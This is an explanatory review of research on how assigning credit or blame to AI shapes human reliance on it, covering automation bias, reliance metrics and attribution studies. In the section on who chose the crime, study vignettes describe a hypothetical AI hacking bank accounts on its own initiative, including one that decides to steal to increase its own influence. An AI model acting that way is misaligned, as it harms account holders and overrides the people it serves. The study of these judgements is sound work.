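# How Giving AI Credit or Blame Affects Reliance on It

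## What credit, blame, reliance and automation bias mean

Attribution is a person's judgement of who or what caused an outcome, or is responsible for it. When people work with artificial intelligence (AI), more parties than usual could get the credit or blame: the user, the system, the company that built it and the employer that bought it. Reliance is the act of following a system's advice or leaving a task to it. Psychologists and computer scientists have mostly studied attribution and reliance separately, but the two may well be connected, since a person who expects the system to be blamed has less reason to check its work. Hospitals, courts and banks commonly count on a human reviewer to do that checking.

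*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives an example that helps distinguish these ideas. A small-business owner whose income is irregular for legitimate reasons applies for a loan. The loan officer thinks the applicant will probably repay it, but isn't very confident. The bank's AI scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's training data included few gig workers, but the system has generally predicted well, so the officer refuses the loan. Suppose the applicant would have repaid it.

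The officer's decision caused the wrong refusal, and so did the label and the developers who chose the data behind it. Causing the refusal is different from deserving blame for it. An officer who knew of the gap in the data seems more blameworthy than one who had not been told, although both would have caused the same refusal. The officer relied on the AI, having leaned against refusing before seeing the label. Had the officer distrusted the applicant from the start, the file would look the same, but the AI would have changed nothing. The bad outcome alone does not show that relying on the AI was a mistake, since sensible choices sometimes turn out badly. Whether the officer knew of the system's weak spot is stronger evidence.

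### Cause, blame and credit

Causal responsibility is how much an agent contributed to an outcome, while moral responsibility is whether the agent is an appropriate target of praise or blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives two examples of causal responsibility without moral responsibility. A young child can cause an outcome without having the capacities that moral responsibility requires, and an adult who causes an explosion by flipping a switch may not be to blame if they had no reason to expect it.

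Credit is responsibility for a good outcome, and blame is responsibility for a bad one. The two are not always symmetrical. According to the same entry, a minor wrong can earn blame, while minimally decent behaviour earns no praise. A finding about blame for errors should therefore be tested before it is applied to credit for successes.

Researchers disagree about whether a machine can deserve blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, an experiment with people in the United States, Japan and Germany, treats the idea as philosophically implausible. Yet its participants on average rated AI systems' moral responsibility above the midpoint of the scale. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* defends the opposite view, that some existing systems can merit blame or praise in at least one everyday sense. Studies of attribution don't need to settle this dispute, because ratings record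 what people judge, whether or not those judgments are correct.

Researchers usually collect such ratings by asking how far people agree with a statement, and the wording matters a lot. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) distinguished eight notions of responsibility in bail decisions. Participants rated separate statements about whether the agent's decision led to an outcome, whether the agent should be blamed or praised for it, and whether the agent should compensate those harmed. Other statements covered the agent's tasks, powers and duty to give reasons. The answers formed two clusters, one for cause, blame, praise and liability and the other for present or future duties. People asked only who is "responsible" could answer in either sense.

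Even within the first cluster, people can answer different questions differently. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had people rate each agent from 0 to 100 on causality, on blame and on how far it could foresee the outcome, and also asked how likely the outcome would have been without that agent. In one scenario, a user orders an AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, and it obeys. Participants gave the AI 62 for causality but 47 for blame, and gave the user 82 for causality and 87 for blame. A single responsibility score would have hidden that difference. The index in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026) carries this risk because it averages five items on legal responsibility, accountability, blame, the duty to prevent error and responsibility for confirming a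 recommendation.

The response format also matters, because the user and the AI can both score high on separate scales, whereas jurors who divide fault among several parties can assign more to one only by assigning less to another. The mock-juror study *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) compares how jurors divide fault before and after the AI is removed from the list of parties who can receive it. The study also separates moral blame from financial responsibility, because someone can blame a machine and still expect its developer to pay.

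### Reliance and the ways it goes wrong

Reliance is a behavior, though it is easy to confuse with trust, which is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may have little trust in a system and have to rely on it anyway. People also rely on systems to save time or lighten their workload, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. To measure reliance, researchers therefore need to observe what people do rather than only ask how much they trust the system.

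An aid is any system, AI or simpler automation, that advises a person or acts under a person's supervision. Over-reliance is relying on an aid when the person would have done better by checking it or deciding alone. Under-reliance is the opposite error. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an aid's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, often after seeing the aid make a mistake. Under-reliance can be more common than over-reliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct answer from the AI, and gave up a correct answer of their own for a wrong one 1.7% of the time.

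Automation bias is narrower than over-reliance. It means using an aid's output in place of one's own checking, a definition that goes back to flight-simulator research in the 1990s. It produces errors of commission, as when a loan officer refuses a good applicant on the system's recommendation despite better evidence in the file, and errors of omission, as when the officer overlooks a forged payslip because the system didn't flag it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies and treats the term as interchangeable with "automation complacency", though other researchers keep the two apart. Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if the contrary evidence was within the person's practical reach, so an operator with an impossible workload who approves a wrong recommendation has made an error, but not from automation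 bias.

The same philosophers divide automation bias by what the person did with that evidence. In the weak form, the person never consults it. The philosophers cite an experiment by Lyell and colleagues (2017), in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong computer advice increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with no advice. One reason for the commission errors was that students looked up less of the information they could have used to check the advice.

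In the strong form, the person knows of the contrary evidence and follows the aid anyway. In the main example, from Rosbach and colleagues (2025), 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in samples with and without AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for a contradictory one from the AI. The change improved accuracy in 29 cases and replaced a correct evaluation with a wrong one in the other 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates.

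The experiment did not control for the experts' confidence, so what looks like bias may be reasonable deference by people unsure of themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that confidence does not matter, because people overtrust a system when they rely on it more than its abilities warrant. The loan officer, they note, was also unsure but had a specific reason to doubt the label. This reply is persuasive about the loan officer but less so about the pathologists, for whom switching helped 29 times and hurt 38 times. The counts are not enough to tell whether an expert facing a particular sample had any grounds for distinguishing good advice from bad. A trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), which the philosophers also cite, has the advantage of a control group. Among players who had judged a partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when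 advice labelled as AI-generated encouraged them to.

Some deference is not automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not find risk-assessment tools especially reliable, but preferred to use them because doing so lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. People who follow advice to protect themselves have not necessarily neglected the evidence or overtrusted the machine. Counting how often people follow advice would not distinguish them from those who have.

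### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure is the share of decisions that match the aid's advice, or agreement fraction. Its weakness is that people often agree with an aid because they thought the same already. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, accordingly define reliance only over disagreements, as the probability

Pr(final decision = AI's advice | AI's advice ≠ person's own first answer).

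Experimenters can estimate reliance by taking a person's first answer, showing the advice and measuring how often people switch to it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a two-step design like this. Agreement and switching rates can differ widely. In one condition of *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), where several AI advisers gave the same answer, the agreement rate was 0.94 and the switching rate was 0.67.

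Neither figure measures whether people relied on the AI well. In an invented example, two loan officers each approve or refuse the same 100 applications, first alone and then with AI advice. Each officer gets 80 right alone, and the AI gets 85 right.

| Officer's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Officer A ends with AI's answer | Officer B ends with AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | 70 | 70 |
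| Wrong | Right | 15 | 12 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | 100 | 89 | 89 |

Both officers end with the AI's answer 89 times, and both switch in 14 of the 25 disagreements. Yet officer A finishes with 90 right answers, better than the officer or the AI alone, and officer B with 76, worse than with no AI. Splitting the disagreements by who was right, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does, shows the difference. Officer A accepts the AI's correction in 12 of 15 cases and rejects its wrong advice in 8 of 10. Officer B accepts the correction in 5 of 15 and rejects the wrong advice in 1 of 10.

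Counting errors on the trials where the aid is wrong measures over-reliance more closely, but the result depends on how the count treats errors people had already made before seeing the advice. Officer A erred on 7 of 15 such trials, and on five of them had made the same error before the advice appeared. Raees and Papangelis explain that the older convention counts those five as over-reliance and a newer one leaves them out. If nobody recorded a first answer, researchers can use an unaided control group instead, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does. If 40% of the unaided group disagrees with the AI on a case and only 10% of the advised group does, the advice has reduced disagreement by 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 75%.

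Counting how often people accept wrong advice can make the best available policy look like over-reliance. An officer with the same first answers who cannot tell good advice from bad might follow the AI in all 25 disagreements. This officer would get 85 right, five more than alone, and no other policy would do better without further information. But the officer would also accept wrong advice at all ten opportunities, the worst possible result on that count. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by defining over-reliance as following the AI more often than a rational decision-maker with the same information would. They treat failure to tell good advice from bad as a separate source of loss, which explains the whole gap between officers A and B.

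Overreliance and underreliance can occur in the same study. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice on 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. They therefore followed about 61% of the wrong advice and rejected about 28% of the right advice. They made the appropriate choice on 63.9% of trials, compared with the 75% they would have reached by always following the AI.

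All these measures suit an aid that gives one answer per case. In a conversation with a chatbot, there is no clear point at which the user accepts the advice, and a user may keep half of a reply and drop the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing users' drafts with their final texts and tracking whether users click on sources.

### What would show that attribution changes reliance

A convincing study would randomly assign people to treatments meant to change their judgements or expectations about credit and blame, then record how they use advice that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. It would check that the treatments changed those judgements or expectations, and rule out that they affected reliance in some other way, such as by changing what people believed about the aid's accuracy.

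Vignette studies, in which people judge a short written scenario, don't measure reliance because nobody in them relies on anything. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine having assessed bank loans with an AI or a human teammate. In the first of four experiments, participants marked their own responsibility for a discriminatory outcome on a slider from 0 to 100. Their answers are good evidence about attribution, but they don't show whether the same people would check the next loan more carefully. Statistical models of what mediates a judgement don't show this either. Liu and Li acknowledge that their data cannot establish which perception came first, because they collected all their ratings in one session, after the scenario.

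User tasks, by contrast, record reliance directly, but the ratings that Raees and Papangelis list as common in such work cover confidence, trust, mental demand, usefulness and understanding, not responsibility. Even when a task measures both reliance and responsibility, a correlation between them is hard to interpret. Seeing the AI fail may make people both blame it more and follow it less, even if the blame itself doesn't affect reliance. Reliance can also shape attribution, because people who override good advice can blame only themselves for the result. The setting also limits what one can infer, since 20 of those 22 studies used novices and 7 simulated the AI.

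Experiments that manipulate accountability or vary the explanation for an AI's error can meet the standard, but many meet only part of it. Telling people that they must justify their decisions may make them feel more responsible, or it may only make them work harder. Researchers cannot separate these effects without measuring attribution.

Field evidence has the advantage of real stakes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) draws on incidents with Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences. But incidents are noticed because something went wrong, and there is no matching count of the times operators rightly followed the same system. Accounts of who was to blame also usually come after the event, too late to have influenced the reliance that led to it.

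Researchers cannot randomly assign people to countries. People in two countries who differ in how they blame AI may also differ in how familiar they are with it, the legal risks they face and how they understand the translated word for "responsible". A link between attribution and reliance would be more plausible if the two varied together across many countries, on the same tasks and with comparable samples. Showing that one causes the other would still take an experiment within each country.

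## How credit and blame could change reliance: the proposed mechanisms

Predictions about how attribution changes reliance conflict. Users who can blame an AI aid might rely on it more, because they expect to escape blame for its errors, or less, because they have come to think it unreliable. The prediction depends on whether attribution changes the user's effort, the user's estimate of the aid, or the consequences the user expects to face for a mistake.

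### Sharing the burden

People who work on a task in a group tend to feel less responsible for it and put in less effort than people who work alone. Psychologists call the drop in effort social loafing. According to the diffusion-of-responsibility account, the same thing happens when people work with machines. Users come to see an automated aid as a teammate, feel that part of the job belongs to it, and check its output less carefully, even if they don't have a high opinion of it. They then make more errors of both omission and commission.

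*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) took the diffusion account from Mosier and Skitka, who had offered it in 1996 alongside two rival explanations. One was that people follow automation to save mental effort, and the other was that they regard the computer as an authority. Diffusion and effort-saving are hard to tell apart because both lead users to check less, but they differ on what should make users check more. If users are only saving effort, they should check more when their workload is lighter, and it shouldn't matter who else shares the task. If they are sharing responsibility, they should check more once someone tells them that the decision is theirs alone, even at the same workload.

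Some evidence suggests that people do trade off responsibility in this way. In *Who gets the fame, who is to blame?*, a 2020 conference study by Christoforakos, Borodkow and Diefenbach, 266 people designed a birthday card with software, then rated how responsible they and the software were for the result. The more responsibility they gave the software, the less they gave themselves (r = −0.30), even though the separate five-point scales allowed them to rate both highly. But the correlation is modest, designing a birthday card is a low-stakes task, and the study did not measure whether anyone checked the software's work.

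Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, applies the idea to weapons and medical systems. Cummings argues that people can offload responsibility onto a computer as they would onto other members of a group, and that its interface can act as a "moral buffer" by distancing users psychologically from the harm they do. The evidence for the buffer is mostly by analogy. In Milgram's obedience experiments, which involved no decision aid, 70% of participants refused to give electric shocks to a person they could see, but only 35% refused when the person was out of sight. Cummings also discusses two military disasters, the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner and the Patriot missile system's attacks on allied aircraft, but confusing displays explain both at least as well as a weakened sense of responsibility. The most direct support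 Cummings cites is a flight-simulation experiment in which people who had to justify their performance made fewer omission and commission errors.

### Learning from outcomes

Credit and blame could also change how reliable users think the AI is. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) adds a third step to the usual two-step design. After making a final decision, users learn whether they and the AI were right, then rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. This new level of trust is likely to affect their next decision. By this mechanism, crediting the AI for a good result would make users think it more reliable and rely on it more, while blaming it for a bad result would do the opposite.

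Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, fitted a mathematical model to this kind of learning. Their 200 participants watched moving coloured dots for one second, saw an AI's prediction of the commonest colour with a confidence score, and judged whether the prediction was right. They did this 50 times, with feedback after each judgement. The colours were in fact equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. In the model, a person's baseline trust *b* changes after every trial:

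new *b* = *b* + α(*g* − *v*)

Here *v* is how likely the person thought the AI was to be right, *g* is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is a learning rate. The correction is larger when *v* is further from *g*. On average, participants initially believed that an AI reporting 50% confidence would be right about 65% of the time. With a learning rate of 0.18, one wrong prediction at that confidence would lower the belief to about 62%, and one right prediction would raise it to about 66%. These changes in percentage points are smaller than the correction itself because the model works in log-odds. A second equation of the same form adjusts how much weight the person gives to the AI's confidence score.

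People learned quickly when higher confidence meant higher accuracy, improving from 62% correct judgements in the first ten trials to 86% in the last ten. When Li and Steyvers reversed the relation, so that high confidence signalled an error, 44% of participants never got much above chance.

The model has no term for credit or blame. Participants had no useful opinion of their own about the dots, so a right prediction could only be due to the AI. In ordinary work, the user also contributes to the outcome. One way to represent this would be to multiply the correction by the share of the outcome that the user attributes to the AI. If that share were zero, the user's estimate of the AI would not change, however good or bad the result.

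People can badly misjudge an AI's share of the credit or blame when feedback comes late. In a naval strategy game designed by Parakh and Feigh for *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use in defence and another how many to send on the attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and had to work out from the course of the game which decisions had hurt them. After a bad game, they tended to fault one adviser and revised decisions that had little to do with the loss. The analysis covers only 26 players, and the researchers inferred whom players blamed largely from how their play changed. Still, the result suggests that learning from outcomes can lead people to change how much they rely on the wrong adviser.

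People also do not always credit the AI for a visible success. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) tested an academic advising session in which the AI sometimes caught and corrected the human adviser's mistakes. These corrections did not raise trust in the AI, while trust in the adviser depended heavily on the adviser's own performance. The researchers infer from the trust ratings that people kept holding the adviser responsible. This evidence is indirect, but it fits the idea that a success changes people's estimate of an aid only if they attribute the success to it.

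### Lasting and passing causes

In Bernard Weiner's attribution theory, the effect of a failure depends on its perceived cause, whereas simple learning treats all failures alike. Psychologists developed the theory largely by studying success and failure at school. Weiner (2018) describes causes by three properties: locus (whether the cause lies inside or outside the person), stability (whether it lasts), and controllability (whether someone could have prevented it). Expectations depend on stability, so people expect more failures if they think the cause will last, but not if they think it will pass. For example, someone turned down for a date may ask again if the other person has flu, but loses hope if the other person has married.

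The psychologist Julian Rotter had earlier noticed that people raise their expectations after succeeding at a task of skill but hardly at all after correctly guessing a coin toss. He attributed this to locus, since skill is internal and luck external. But skill is also stable, unlike luck, so the comparison could not show which property was responsible. Weiner argues that it was stability, and counts the link between stability and expectation among the field's replicable findings.

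The theory extends to aids. In the loan example, an officer who attributes the wrong label to the shortage of gig workers in the training data will expect more such errors and should rely on the system less. An officer who thinks a corrupted file caused the error has no reason to change anything. The scope of the cause also matters, although Weiner does not count scope among the established properties. The shortage is a reason to doubt the system's judgement of gig workers, but it gives little reason to doubt its judgement of salaried applicants.

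In Weiner's scheme, blame depends on whether the cause of a failure was controllable, while expectations depend on whether it is stable, so people can blame someone for an error without relying on the system less, or the reverse. If a careless engineer caused a one-day fault, the officer may blame the developer severely but use the system as before the next day. If no available data could have made the system accurate about gig workers, nobody may be to blame, yet the officer has good reason to stop using it for them. A study that measured only blame would predict reliance wrongly in both cases. However, Weiner's evidence mostly concerns how people explain human successes and failures, so its application to AI needs separate tests that vary the explanation for the same AI error.

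### Claiming the successes

People often take credit for good results and blame bad ones on something else. Li, Cui and Hsieh (2024), in *Whose Responsibility, Humans or Automation?*, expect users of automation to do the same, overestimating their own contribution to the team and underestimating the automation's. They built a simulated self-driving car to test this. If they are right, users will blame the aid for its failures but remember many of its successes as their own. They will then underrate the aid, overrate themselves, and rely on the aid too little. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) reason similarly that people who overestimate their own ability will under-rely on AI advice.

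People sometimes refuse an aid they know is better than they are. In experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They saw an automated detector's answer only after giving their own. They then chose whether to be paid, in cafeteria coupons, for their own answers or the detector's on ten random trials. Of the students who had just learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers.

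Self-serving attribution does not obviously explain that choice. The students answered before seeing the detector's verdicts and were scored separately from it, so they could not have mistaken its successes for their own, although they could still have excused their own mistakes. Whether people answer before or after seeing the verdict also seems to matter. In a similar experiment that showed the verdict first, participants erred on 27% of the trials where the detector was wrong and 13% of those where it was right, a difference that Dzindolet and colleagues interpreted as over-reliance.

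Some users show the opposite of self-serving bias. Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, found that people often wrongly blamed themselves for bad results, and that their self-confidence, more than their confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions. The researchers describe a vicious cycle in which a poor AI leads the user into an error, and the user takes the blame, loses confidence and accepts more of the AI's suggestions. Self-serving bias would have protected these users from this cycle by leading them to blame the AI instead.

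### An illustration of how far estimates can move

This invented example shows how attribution could turn an accurate record into a wrong decision. An aid has been right in 70 of 100 cases. Three users have seen the same record, but each leaves out different cases when judging the aid.

| What the user does | Successes counted | Failures counted | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everything | 70 | 30 | 70/100 = 70% |
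| Excuses half the aid's failures | 70 | 15 | 70/85 ≈ 82% |
| Claims half the aid's successes | 35 | 30 | 35/65 ≈ 54% |

Suppose that each user must either leave the whole task to the aid or do it alone, and knows how accurate they are alone. The user who excuses failures is right 75% of the time alone, so should work without the aid, which is right 70% of the time. But this user expects the aid to be right 82% of the time, hands the task over, and gets five fewer answers right in every hundred. The user who claims successes is right 60% of the time alone, so should hand the task over, but expects the aid to be right only 54% of the time. This user works alone and gets ten fewer answers right in every hundred than the aid would.

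Either bias does harm only if the user's own accuracy falls between the estimate and the truth. Someone who is correct 90% of the time will rightly work alone under all three estimates, and someone who is correct 50% of the time will rightly use the aid under all three. This is why Dzindolet and colleagues argue that an aid's predicted reliability means little without a standard of comparison. Attribution could therefore change participants' beliefs in an experiment without changing their reliance, because they were much more or much less accurate than the aid.

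The general rule is easiest to see in odds. If a user claims a fraction *c* of the aid's successes and excuses a fraction *e* of its failures, then

estimated odds = true odds × (1 − *c*)/(1 − *e*).

Excusing half of the AI's failures doubles the user's estimate of the odds that it is right, and taking credit for half of its successes halves that estimate. A user who does both estimates the AI's accuracy at 35/50, or 70%, which is correct, so the two biases can cancel out. Users can misjudge their own accuracy in the same way. A user who is right 60% of the time and excuses half of their own mistakes will estimate their accuracy at 60/80, or 75%, and will refuse the AI's help even if they correctly estimate its accuracy at 70%.

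Excusing a failure is sometimes justified. If a corrupted file caused 15 of the 30 failures and the bank has fixed the fault, 82% is the better forecast. But a bad excuse would raise the loan officer's estimate just as much.

### Choosing what is easiest to defend

On the expected-blame account, a user may judge the aid accurately and still choose the worse option because it is easier to defend. The user considers who would be blamed if following the advice turned out badly, and who would be blamed if overriding it did. The Canadian judges and lawyers who preferred risk-assessment tools because the tools lowered their professional risk seem to have reasoned this way. Christoforakos and colleagues raise a similar worry about companies, where employees might take excessive risks if they could blame the software for a disastrous decision.

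In the example above, a little extra blame would be enough to change whether the user follows the aid. The user who is right 75% of the time will make 25 errors in 100 cases when working alone and 30 when following the aid. If all errors carry the same blame, working alone is safer. But if an error made against the aid's advice carries more than 1.2 times the blame of an error made by following it, following the aid brings less total blame. The user will then follow an aid they know is less accurate than they are. If people are instead blamed more for trusting a machine, the prediction reverses. The user who is right 60% of the time will refuse the better aid once an error made by following it carries more than about 1.33 times the blame of an error made alone.

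Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish appraisal errors, in which operators misjudge the aid or themselves, from action errors, in which they knowingly pick the option with the lower expected outcome. Learning, mistaken excuses and self-serving bias all lead to appraisal errors, which accurate performance figures could in principle correct. Such figures would not help a user who already knows them and is avoiding blame. That user's choice is an error only from the point of view of the bank or the patient, and the remedy would be to change who is held responsible for which outcomes.

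Blaming the aid therefore has opposite effects in the two accounts. Past blame makes an aid look worse, so people should use it less. But if people expect to be able to blame the aid later, it offers them more protection from blame, so they should use it more. Both expected blame and diffusion of responsibility can make people check less. If nobody will ever learn how users decided, however, concern about blame should largely disappear, while diffusion should persist because it concerns how responsible users feel.

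### Reliance as a cause, and causes of both

Reliance may also influence attribution, if handing more of a task to a machine makes people hold the machine more responsible for it. Cummings argues that decision-support tools can lead operators to give up a sense of responsibility because they see the automation as in charge. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* makes the related point that using AI can alter people's sense of responsibility, meaning how critically they think about the consequences of their actions.

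*Self-Evaluation in AI-Assisted Cognition* (Maier, 2026) includes this direction in a framework for how people judge their own performance when they work with AI. The seventh of the framework's eight "axes" concerns trust and the attribution of success. According to Maier, users are more likely to misattribute a success when their trust in the AI exceeds its verified reliability, when they delegate more control to it, when its contribution is hard to see, and when they check less themselves. For example, a student might submit a chatbot's fluent essay without checking it, then take the good mark as evidence of their own ability.

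Maier's arrows and symbols show only the direction of each relation. The relations are conceptual, and Maier has not fitted them to data or estimated their size. The framework also cannot settle whether taking credit for the AI's successes makes people rely on it less or more. The self-serving account, if it is right, predicts less reliance, yet Maier links the same mistake with excessive dependence. Both could be true of different people. A student who thinks "I can write well" may put the chatbot aside, while one who thinks "I write well this way" has reason to keep using it.

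Attribution and reliance may also have a common cause. Someone who sees a system as capable and autonomous may both leave more work to it and hold it more responsible for the result, without either judgement influencing the other. In the birthday-card study, people who thought the software was more autonomous gave it more responsibility (r = 0.39) and themselves less (r = −0.35). The software's responsibility and their own were also negatively correlated (r = −0.30). A rough calculation from the published correlations shrinks this to about −0.19 among people who saw the software as equally autonomous, so perceived autonomy would account for roughly a third of the apparent trade-off. Christoforakos and colleagues did not vary the software's autonomy experimentally, so its causal role is uncertain, and they did not measure reliance. But if perceived autonomy also correlated with reliance at,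 say, 0.5, it would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.2 between holding a system responsible and relying on it.

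## How observers divide credit and blame between people and AI

People who judge someone else's work with AI have no mistakes of their own to excuse, so their judgements show how they divide responsibility when they have little need to protect themselves. Researchers mostly study these judgements with vignettes about accidents and wrongdoing, and they have studied credit much less than blame.

### An AI that only gives warnings

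Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked whether people hold even a very simple AI responsible. In their first experiment, 746 people read about a driver whose car had an AI-powered warning system. The story varied in whether the system was active or inactive, whether it used a voice or vibrations in the steering wheel, and whether the driver crashed or avoided a crash. Each participant read one version, then rated from −100 to 100 how far they agreed that the driver was responsible and how far they agreed that the AI was. In a second experiment, 194 people read the crash story with a warning system that did not use AI. The table shows how average ratings changed when the system was active instead of inactive.

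| Warning system | Outcome | Change in driver's responsibility | Change in system's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Crash | −28 | +47 |
| AI | No crash | −43 | +137 |
| Mechanical | Crash | −17 | −14 |

Observers assigned some responsibility for the crash to an active AI but not to an active mechanical system. The evidence that only an AI reduces the driver's responsibility is weaker. In the main analysis, the 28-point drop in the driver's responsibility with the AI was statistically significant and the 17-point drop with the mechanical system was not, but Longin and colleagues did not test whether the two drops differed. Their second experiment also did not include a scenario where the crash was avoided, so people might give a mechanical alarm credit too.

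The AI got far more credit than blame. Its rating was 86 points higher when the driver avoided the crash than when the driver crashed, while the driver's rating differed by only 3 points. The researchers compare this to an "other-serving bias" in advice between people, who tend to see an adviser as having more control over good outcomes than bad ones. A simpler explanation is that an assistant has done its job by warning of a danger, even if the driver then crashes, so there is little to blame it for. Testing a story in which the warning was late or wrong would help separate the two explanations. The driver lost more credit than blame to the AI (43 points versus 28), similar to what other studies report for people who use language models.

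Participants strongly agreed that the AI was a tool, whether or not it was active and whether or not the car crashed. People don't usually hold tools responsible for anything, but six studies in *Crossed Wires* suggest how someone could see the AI as a tool and still hold it responsible. Participants in those studies also blamed an artefact that violated a norm, but they seemed to use "blame" and "responsible" in a broad sense that did not imply moral guilt. A driver might blame a faulty alarm in this sense without thinking that it has a conscience. This broad sense alone doesn't explain why people spared the mechanical system, but they may expect more of an AI.

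### Who chose the crime

A warning system leaves the decision to the driver, but Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI decides. In most of their vignettes, an AI hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after an exchange with a user, Henry Brown. When Brown orders the hacking, as in the scenario described earlier, participants put most of the blame on him. In a second version, Brown asks the AI only to "generate money quickly", and the AI chooses to hack the accounts. Participants rated the AI in this version at 80 out of 100 for causality and 74 for blame, compared with 51 and 50 for Brown.

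In a third version, Brown only tells the AI about his political projects and his wish to fund a campaign. The AI infers that money would increase its own influence and decides to steal some. This AI chooses the goal as well as the means, yet the ratings hardly moved (78 and 73 for the AI, 48 and 49 for Brown). Once the AI chose the crime, further autonomy seems to have made little difference. Brown still got a blame rating of 49, although he had only talked about his plans.

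Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the person did the hacking. These are the average blame ratings:

| Who instructs whom | Instruction | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person instructs AI | Hack the bank | 87 | 47 |
| AI instructs person | Hack the bank | 57 | 87 |
| Person instructs AI | Make money | 50 | 74 |
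| AI instructs person | Make money | 26 | 94 |

People blamed a person more than an AI for the same act, and they treated obedience as a much better excuse for the AI. Being told to hack the bank lowered an AI hacker's blame from 74 to 47, but a human hacker's only from 94 to 87. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse, although they did not measure perceived control. The researchers recruited participants for the swapped stories separately instead of assigning everyone at random to one of the four versions, which weakens the comparison. The second group was about seven years older on average. That age difference is unlikely to explain the 40-point gap between human and AI hackers who were told to act, but it makes smaller gaps less certain.

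The user's blame also depended on who else was in the story. In a fourth experiment, the vignette included a developer who had either found in testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway, or had skipped the tests. Participants judged these two developers about equally. Adding a developer lowered the user's ratings, especially when the AI had chosen the crime, but barely changed the AI's. A fifth experiment split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a software agent that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, his blame rating fell from 50 to 28 and his causality rating from 51 to 25. His actions were the same, and the separate scales allowed participants to hold the software responsible without lowering his ratings. An account of an accident that names more components may make the user look less responsible.

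### Comparing people with machines

In Carro and Lagnado's stories, one party instructs the other. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) studied cases in which a person and a machine act autonomously and both contribute to the harm. Across three studies, 628 people judged vignettes about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. They blamed agents who had violated a norm more than agents who had not, and in the first two studies this difference was about the same for people and machines. In the third, blame for one agent reduced blame for the other, regardless of which was the machine.

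The two sets of results conflict. Part of the reason may be that a machine acting on its own can't be excused as following an order, so people judge it as they would a person. That can't be the whole explanation, because Carro and Lagnado's participants gave a person 94 and an AI 74 when each had chosen the crime independently. The setting may also matter, since a driving or medical system has a recognised job and standards, whereas it is less obvious what norms people apply to a general-purpose AI that robs a bank.

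Even studies of driving disagree about whether people blame the human or the machine more. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes a study in which almost 5,000 people judged accidents in cars that a human and a machine drove together. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* contrasts this study with one by Franklin and colleagues, who found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation they tested. It concludes that who gets more blame depends on what researchers compare.

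The choice of comparison also explains an apparent contradiction about users. Longin and colleagues found that an active AI makes a driver look less responsible, but Nyilasy and colleagues found that an AI teammate makes an employee look more responsible. In Nyilasy and colleagues' second experiment, 602 people read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI or a human colleague, and whose team made an error. Participants used a slider to divide 100 points of responsibility between the two team members. They gave the employee about 65 points when the teammate was an AI, and between 51 and 54 when it was a person. The gap was similar whether the team had falsified clients' finances or only mixed up file numbers.

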